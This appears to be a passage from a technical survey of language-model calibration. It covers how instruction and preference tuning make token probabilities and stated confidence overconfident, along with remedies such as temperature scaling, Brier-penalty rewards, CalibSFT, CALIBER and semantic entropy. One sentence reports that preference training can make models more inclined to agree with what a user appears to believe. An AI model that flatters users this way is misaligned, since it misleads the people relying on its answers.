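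The result is worse when people preferred the less likely answer. The reference model gave that answer a probability of 0.4, and training raised it to 0.83. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options, so the score stays above 0.5 however large $T$ becomes.

### Polarized probabilities in open models

OpenAI's comparison covered one model, whose weights remain private. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, extended it to open-weight models from five providers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the comparison with base models, they used the probabilities of the option letters on four multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tried four prompts and chose the one that gave valid letters the most probability, so that base models would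 not look uncertain merely because of a poor prompt.

Instruction tuning raised ECE by amounts that varied widely between models. A more consistent change was that most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single letter. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence, which means scores above the actual accuracy. Because polarized scores are close to 1, ECE can be low when accuracy is high, so a low ECE on easy questions doesn't rule out polarization. ECE was much higher on questions that required reasoning than on factual ones.

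P(True) was similarly polarized in the long-response test. Several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, and Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the scores and correctness. This part of the study does not show how much of the polarization comes from tuning, because it included no base models and the responses contained step-by-step reasoning, which can by itself push later probabilities towards 1.

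### Confident errors in five model families

Wrong answers with high scores are the harmful ones for an operator who trusts those scores. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. They asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and always took the most probable token. In the table, the share wrong is the error rate among answers that scored at least 0.95, calculated from their counts.

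| | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

If a model is well calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it scores at 0.95 or higher should be wrong. The base models meet that standard, but the tuned models' error rates are far above 5%. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 98.6% of them, so grading mistakes don't explain the gap. On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects of low to middling popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

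The paper's tables conflict, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the direction of the change. In the main results, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, but in the breakdown of the same questions by dataset, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B goes from 50 to 1,768 confident errors in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. For these official releases, every version of the counts shows at least a tenfold rise in confident errors.

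Part of the rise in confident errors comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues also gave the tuned models a bare "Q: … A:" prompt without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. All three still had at least four times as many as their base versions, so the change in the weights matters. But removing the format eliminated 49%, 66% and 85% of the increase, respectively, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' prompt included two solved examples and the bare prompt had none.

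#### What happens in the layers

To see where the certainty arises, Huang and colleagues compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden states of earlier layers into token probabilities with the same step the model normally applies to its last layer. In tuned Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the final top token ranked first from layer 27.3 onward on average when it was right and from layer 28.4 when it was wrong. Its lead over the second token, measured in logits, stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4. In the base model, the top token took first place about as late, but wrong tokens rarely gained such a large lead.

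Huang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of layers 16 and 24 in Mistral-7B after ten passes of DPO. The probes separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, which suggests that the internal states can give early warning of a confident error. They infer the opposite from the matching paths above, but the logit lens can miss such information because it reads middle layers through a conversion built for the last one. The paper is also inconsistent about the middle layers. The main text describes their output as equally uncertain in all groups, while an appendix reports a sharp drop in entropy at layer 16 after tuning.

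The scores still carry some information about which answers are more likely to be correct. Among answers that all scored at least 0.95, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.66 for tuned Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

### Which stage of training does it

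The Tülu 3 models, built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, are among the few released at every stage of training. Their answers stay close to three tokens long throughout, so length does not distort the scores. The stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions paired with good responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran all four checkpoints on the same questions. The two middle columns are percentages of all questions.

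| Checkpoint | Scored ≥ 0.95 and right | Scored ≥ 0.95 and wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Each training stage increases the number of confident errors. SFT roughly quadruples it, DPO more than doubles it again, and RLVR adds another 37%. RLVR barely changes the share of confident answers that are wrong, though, because it increases the number of confident correct answers by almost the same proportion.

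A second series of checkpoints, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors drop from 186 to 13 after SFT and then jump to 655 after DPO. The drop is probably an effect of length, because the SFT model answers in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in wording keeps their average probability below 0.95. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model has slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. Huang and colleagues also cite the falling entropy of the first token as a measure that does not depend on length. But when a model answers in whole sentences, the first token may be only "The", and its entropy then doesn't measure how certain the model is about the fact.

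*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about SFT. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), using the same data from seven benchmarks. SFT gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, and the study recommends it when confidence scores matter. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose. Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as their last training step, so the result also means that SFT can repair a model's confidence scores after reinforcement learning.

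Theory also favours SFT if it trains on the right answers. Take 100 questions that the model cannot tell apart, where A is the right answer to 60 and B to the rest. SFT minimizes the log loss, $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. This is smallest at $p = 0.6$, the true frequency, because log loss, like the Brier score, is a strictly proper scoring rule. If a program instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is largest when the model always answers A ($p = 1$). If "I don't know" also scores 0, as it does on most benchmarks, abstaining never scores higher than answering.

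This depends on the training examples reflecting how often each answer is right. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the training data included questions that asked the model to evaluate answers, so the model was trained directly on correctness. Tülu 3's SFT stage used about 940,000 general examples, most of which probably taught the model how to respond rather than how often it is right. That difference may explain why SFT looks harmful in one study and helpful in the other.

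Findings also differ for models trained to reason at length. Müller and colleagues found OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral polarized, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 less so and better calibrated. They suspect the cause is differences in the providers' training, most of which is not public. Their Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with that of Ma and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B's answer tokens scored almost exactly 1 after long reasoning in mathematics. One study used option letters and the other free answers, and neither separates the effect of reasoning from that of training.

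### Confident wording and the model's own answers

The reward in the derivation can favour tone as well as factual content. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher rewards to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. Under the formula, if confident wording earns 0.5 more reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that hedged in half of its answers before training will hedge in about 27% of them afterwards. The paper also tested two pairs of models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge, and the versions with preference training stated higher confidence than those without it. Its proposed remedies change the reward and require no additional correctness labels. Stated confidence can still be useful despite this bias, since some RLHF models state numbers that are better calibrated than their token probabilities.

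Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe an earlier 2026 study, also led by Sanz-Guerrero, in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented by the user. P(True) normally scores the model's own answer, so moving that answer into the user's turn could lower the score without any change in the answer. The lower score would not necessarily be more accurate, because preference training can also make models more inclined to agree with what a user appears to believe.

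### Repairs

Xiao and colleagues tested repairs on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained with DPO or RLHF. They chose models that were notably poorly calibrated and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B because it was already decently calibrated, so the starting values are not typical. They fitted each repair on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science), then tested it on 2,000 new questions from those sets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge. Each cell gives the ECE of the chosen answers, first on the new questions from those three sets and then on ARC-Challenge.

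| | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Vicuna-7B | Olmo 2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.201 / 0.132 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.080 / 0.099 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error on the familiar sets, much less than Guo and colleagues achieved on their image classifier in 2017. One would expect this if preference training shifts the log odds by different amounts on different questions.

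A more flexible version uses a separate temperature for each token. A small network takes the hidden state $h_t$ at each position and predicts a temperature $T(h_t)$, which divides the logits at that position. In the earlier example, it could assign 5.93 to the first question and 1.91 to the second, restoring the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The network has to learn from labelled text which tokens need a higher temperature, and its builder needs access to the hidden states. This method still cannot correct the probabilities when people preferred the less likely answer.

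In calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues continued training the model on the correct option letters with the ordinary log loss. They attribute the improvement to the model learning more about the subject, which lowers its confidence in wrong answers. Accuracy rose on all four models, but the log loss also rewards calibration directly. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was far better than temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral but slightly worse for the other two. The ranking also depends on the measure, since temperature scaling had the lower ECE for every model on the familiar sets when the error was averaged over all four letters.

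More training does not always help. When Xiao and colleagues also trained on the text of the questions, Llama's accuracy on the familiar sets rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. On ARC-Challenge its accuracy rose by only two points. They explain these results with a threshold, which is the highest accuracy that a model of a given design can reach with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, training can restore calibration without a loss of accuracy. Above it, some calibration error is unavoidable by definition. Their paper leaves open how to find the threshold for a real architecture, so an operator cannot use it to predict whether training will restore calibration.

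Someone with access to the base model can recalibrate the tuned model without labels. They run both models on unlabeled questions and fit a temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence close to the base model's. They should use only questions on which the two models give the same answer. Otherwise the base model's confidence refers to a different answer, and matching it would make the tuned model underconfident if the tuned model is more accurate. On multiple-choice questions, this method can work about as well as fitting a temperature on labels. It requires a well-calibrated base model, and most commercial providers do not offer theirs.

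Huang and colleagues propose preventing the damage during preference training by capping the margin $m$ in DPO, with a lower cap when the reference model is uncertain. Once a pair's margin reaches the cap, the pair stops changing the model. After one pass through the data, this reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors only from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, which is far more than usual, standard DPO had 2,409 confident errors and the capped version had 1,559. The capped model's ECE was still 0.332 at that point, compared with 0.391 for standard DPO.

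## Asking the model to state its confidence

A model's stated confidence depends on how the user asks for it, and most models without special training give high numbers for both right and wrong answers.

### Prompt forms

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the first four forms in this table. The outputs are illustrative.

| Form | Request | Possible output | Score |
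|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | A best guess and the probability that it is correct | 1869, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second turn | A guess, then its probability in a new message | 1869, then 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Several candidates | Several guesses, each with a probability | 1869: 0.7, 1859: 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Verbal label | A guess and a phrase from a list | 1869, "Likely" | The number assigned to "Likely" |
| Answer or pass | An answer or a pass, under a stated penalty for errors | 1869 | At least the break-even value |

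The prompt can ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability. This approach draws on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. If the model states its confidence in words instead, each phrase has to be converted into a number. Tian and colleagues took one set of values from a survey of 123 people on social media, and another from how often the answers given with each phrase were right. The second set requires answers already marked right or wrong, so it is a form of recalibration.

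The answer-or-pass form reveals confidence through a choice. If a right answer earns 1 point, a pass earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, then answering pays when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the break-even value is 0.75. A user can repeat the question with other penalties to narrow the range, provided the model's choices follow the stated penalties.

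A model's decision to abstain and its stated confidence do not necessarily measure the same thing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses linear fits to remove the part of stated confidence that token probabilities predict, and the part of token probabilities that stated confidence predicts. It then measures how well each remainder predicts whether the answer is correct and whether the model later abstains. If the title's conclusion is right, stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model will answer than to whether the answer is correct.

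### Early results from 2023 and 2024

Tian and colleagues tested five models trained with RLHF on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exams) and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They concluded that stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. However, the commercial models did not return token probabilities, so the researchers used sampling agreement as the baseline, measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

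The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, in that order. Tian and colleagues describe averaging the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy within the bins, so these values may not be comparable with ECE values in other papers.

| | Ten samples | One stated guess | Best of four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.256 / 0.451 | 0.068 / 0.234 / 0.389 | 0.054 / 0.065 / 0.203 |
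| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.219 / 0.445 | 0.024 / 0.201 / 0.350 | 0.041 / 0.056 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.216 / 0.432 | 0.049 / 0.265 / 0.440 | 0.075 / 0.151 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.181 / 0.409 | 0.072 / 0.204 / 0.345 | 0.072 / 0.048 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.266 / 0.405 | 0.071 / 0.196 / 0.386 | 0.069 / 0.105 / 0.231 |

A single stated guess had a lower ECE than the samples in 12 of the 15 cases, and the best of four guesses did in 14. Asking for the probability in a second turn often gave worse results. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, it raised the ECE from 0.234 to 0.340. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve the results.

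Llama's results were mixed because its stated numbers were better scaled but often ranked answers less well. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where a larger area is better. Using a single stated guess instead of samples lowered Llama's area from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, but raised it from 0.407 to 0.502 on TruthfulQA.

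A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues is often cited for the opposite conclusion. Cacioli (2026) writes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that the study found persistent miscalibration across different ways of asking. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) cite it as showing that stated scores cluster near the top of the range and that combining several sampled responses improves calibration.

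Both studies can be right, because one compares methods and the other describes the absolute level of calibration. GPT-4's ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is better than 0.445 but still very poor. The studies also use samples differently. Tian and colleagues compared stated numbers with agreement between samples, while the other study combined several responses, which can separate answers that share the same stated number.

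### Clustering on a few high values

The confidence that models state usually falls within a small part of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models stated one of a few high values for most answers, and fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence was concentrated on high values for wrong answers too.

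Such scores are of little use for selective answering. In Cacioli's test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, though only 57.2% were right. The AUROC was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance.

The problem is worst on questions the model rarely answers correctly. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model from Cohere on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, the model had an accuracy of 5.1% and an ECE of 0.942, which implies an average stated confidence of about 99%.

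Not every model is this extreme. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. Its stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high when they were above 0.5. Forecasts stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time, and those stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

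Published calibration figures for the leading commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the developers' reports they checked. Cacioli writes that his research programme tested seven frontier models and that the stated confidence of all seven failed a validity check, which tests whether the scores are informative, not how well calibrated they are. The detailed figures come from much smaller open models, and it is unclear how far they apply to the largest systems.

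### Where the number comes from

A model could work out its confidence only when the user asks for it, or it could evaluate the answer earlier and retrieve the result when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA and without written reasoning. In their prompts, a line break follows the answer, and the request for a confidence rating comes after it. The hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request.

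Researchers took the hidden state at the line break after an answer for which the model had stated low confidence, and copied it into a run where the model had stated high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, and changes at the token just after the line break had no effect. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 26, while changes at the colon just before the rating affected it in later layers. This order is consistent with the model storing an evaluation at the end of the answer and retrieving it when it writes the rating.

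The route from the line break to the rating is less certain. When Kumaran and colleagues used a short prompt and blocked the colon from drawing on the line break, the rating's first token changed in about 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking the question and answer instead had no more effect than the control. With their longer main prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, and they suspect that the information then passes through the hundred or more tokens in between. They describe retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

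Hidden states at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token probabilities. It still predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

#### Do confidence and correctness share a direction?

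Miao and Ungar tested whether a model represents its stated confidence in the same way as its real chance of being right. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. They then compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances but does not use it when stating its confidence.

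The small cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random vectors with thousands of components are almost always close to right angles. Even exactly perpendicular weights can produce correlated scores, because the covariance of the two scores also depends on the covariance $\Sigma$ of the hidden states $h$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a^\top h,\; w_c^\top h) = w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c$$

The probes also used different prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer. The other asked the model how confident it was that it could answer correctly, without giving an answer, so it measures confidence in an ability rather than in a particular answer.

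A second comparison defined one direction for confidence and one for accuracy, each as the difference between the average hidden states for high and low values. The two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in one response. This is a reason to ask for the rating separately, though Tian and colleagues often got better calibration by asking for the answer and rating in one turn rather than two.

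The confidence direction affects what the model writes. When Miao and Ungar added multiples of it to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B during mathematics questions, the average stated confidence moved from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set the size of the adjustment, and report calibration four to seven times better. This method needs the same labels and access to activations as a probe, so it loses the main advantages of stated confidence.

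In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, one model's stated numbers ranked forecasts almost as well as a trained probe did, both with an AUROC of about 0.76. The main fault in the stated numbers was their calibration, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards right answers whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

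$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

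Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest confidence of $p$ earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, and the model could get the maximum of 0 by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss creates a similar problem. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0.

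Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. Compared with the ordinary reward, the new reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. The gain came mostly from the reward rather than the prompt, since a model trained with the ordinary reward still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number.

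On six unfamiliar datasets, ECE was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one, so large calibration errors remained. The derivation shows which stated confidence maximizes the reward, but a model can learn to estimate $p$ only from the questions it trains on. Damani and colleagues also found that the model still gave contradictory answers to the same question, and its confidences in them added up to more than 1.

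*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward, written in expanded form. Training with it lowered ECE on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Before training, the model's last layers favoured high digits whether the answer was right or wrong, but afterwards they favoured low digits for many wrong answers. The changes were concentrated where the model writes its confidence, which suggests that training helped the model make better use of information it already had.

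### Widening the range first

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model actually states. Suppose the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that this value earns $u_i$ on average, and that $J$ is the average reward over all values. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient for the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

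If a model states a confidence of 0.3 once in a thousand responses, the push towards 0.3 during training is only a thousandth of the difference in reward, no matter how suitable 0.3 would be. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues and found that its stated confidence stayed at a few high values. The model solved 39.1% fewer problems on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

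Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which equals the success rate.

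Since 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues selected an equal number of responses for each target value. They trained the model to write the target after every response, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right. The selection changes how often each target occurs, so the proof that these targets encourage calibrated confidence no longer applies exactly. In their experiments, calibration did not get worse.

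CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, on familiar and unfamiliar sets. Without reinforcement learning, it generalized poorly, with an AUROC of 0.612 on unfamiliar sets, compared with 0.657 for the untrained model.

### Estimates before and after reasoning

Before reasoning, a model can only estimate its ability to solve the problem, while afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues train a model to give both estimates. Their method, CALIBER, rewards the early estimate for matching the share of sampled attempts that succeed and the late estimate for matching the correctness of the answer. They evaluate only the late estimate.

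The early estimate needed a separate training stage. All attempts at a question shared one target, so the reward for this estimate varied little between attempts, and the other rewards outweighed it. The early estimates collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained their 7-billion-parameter model on the early estimate alone for 400 of its 500 steps, and their 30-billion-parameter model for 100 steps.

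The table compares results within each model. The test sets differ between studies. For the Cohere models, the unfamiliar columns are simple averages over GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Model and training | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier penalty added | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
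| Qwen3-8B, Brier penalty | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-8B, CalibSFT, then Brier penalty | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| Cohere 7B, Brier penalty | 0.092 | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.690 |
| Cohere 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.157 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| Cohere 30B, Brier penalty | 0.029 | 0.237 | 0.807 | 0.699 |
| Cohere 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.797 | 0.754 |

Every method has a much higher ECE on unfamiliar questions. On these questions, CALIBER improved the scale of the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence scores but not their ranking, and improved both for the larger model. Finlay and colleagues chose among several saved versions of each model by their results on the familiar test set, so the figures for that set are probably somewhat optimistic for all their methods.

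To check that the targets mattered, they swapped the two, rewarding the early estimate for the single answer and the late one for the success rate. The swap did not hurt the smaller model on the familiar set, where its ECE was 0.024 instead of 0.028, but it raised ECE for both models on all three unfamiliar sets. The reasoning changed the estimates only slightly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 percentage points on average when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

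### A failed attempt to teach sampling results

A model that could state the result of sampling in one response would avoid most of the computation that sampling requires. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to do this and registered his plan and stopping rule in advance. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. He then trained it to state 5% confidence if none of the ten answers was right, 95% if all were, and values in between for the rest.

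The plan included only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on errors. This left 1,107 questions, almost all with high targets. The model therefore had almost no examples of when to state a low number, and could fit the training data well by always stating a high one. On held-out questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rule, the study should stop.

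Cacioli then ran an unregistered experiment with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501. The model now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was badly calibrated at both values, since 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95% were right. Accuracy again fell to about 50%. The filtered training had caused the same drop, so the wrong answers in the larger set are probably not the main reason.

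He compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples. The 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were right. Unlike sampling agreement, this count requires the correct answers, so 0.999 is not a realistic target for an operator.

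## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Sampling agreement needs a way to decide which answers mean the same thing, but it doesn't need known correct answers or access to the model's internals.

### From samples to a score

The program sends the question $m$ times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ, and groups the answers that have the same meaning. If group $k$ contains $m_k$ answers, its share is $\hat p_k = m_k/m$. The agreement score of an answer is the share of its group. Semantic entropy combines the shares of all the groups:

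$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k$$

If ten answers to the Suez question fall into groups of seven for 1869, two for 1859 and one for 1871, the answer 1869 gets an agreement score of 0.7. The entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Each answer to a question has its own agreement score, but entropy is a single value for the whole question. The answer 1871 has an agreement score of 0.1, but the entropy is 0.80 whichever answer the user sees. Tao and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their 80-model study partly for this reason. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three answers other than 1869 all differed from one another, the agreement score for 1869 would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

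Suppose all ten answers are 1859. The agreement score is 1 and the entropy is 0, just as they would be if all ten were 1869. Both scores measure how stable the model's answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. Taking more samples doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Exact matching works for numbers and other very short answers. On mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer from each response, standardized its format and compared the results directly. On trivia questions, the same procedure would count "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers and make the model look less certain than it was.

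An entailment model is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers count as the same if each follows from the other, given the question. The classifier needs the question because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier and checked it by hand on 300 generated answers. It judged 92.7% correctly on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages.

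Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

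A looser rule, used for short claims, accepts entailment in one direction if neither answer contradicts the other. This rule can group answers that disagree. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first and the program compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, all three end up in the same group.

The third option is a judge model, a general language model that receives the question and two answers and decides whether they match. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. A judge can still miss a small difference that matters. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the correct answer, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If the judge missed the difference in the last letter, it would group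 the right and wrong answers together, and the measured agreement would be complete.

### The origin of semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over texts is 0.94, but it drops to 0.33 when the first two texts count as one answer. They tested the method on OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. It predicted correctness better than ordinary entropy, word overlap between samples and P(True), and its advantage grew with model size.

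The 2023 paper's formula averaged $-\ln \hat p_k$ over the groups, so a group of one counted as much as a group of seven. For the 7-2-1 example, it gives 1.42 instead of 0.80. The paper called the estimate unbiased, but that would require averaging over the samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticizes the 2023 paper for introducing the measure without proper theoretical grounding.

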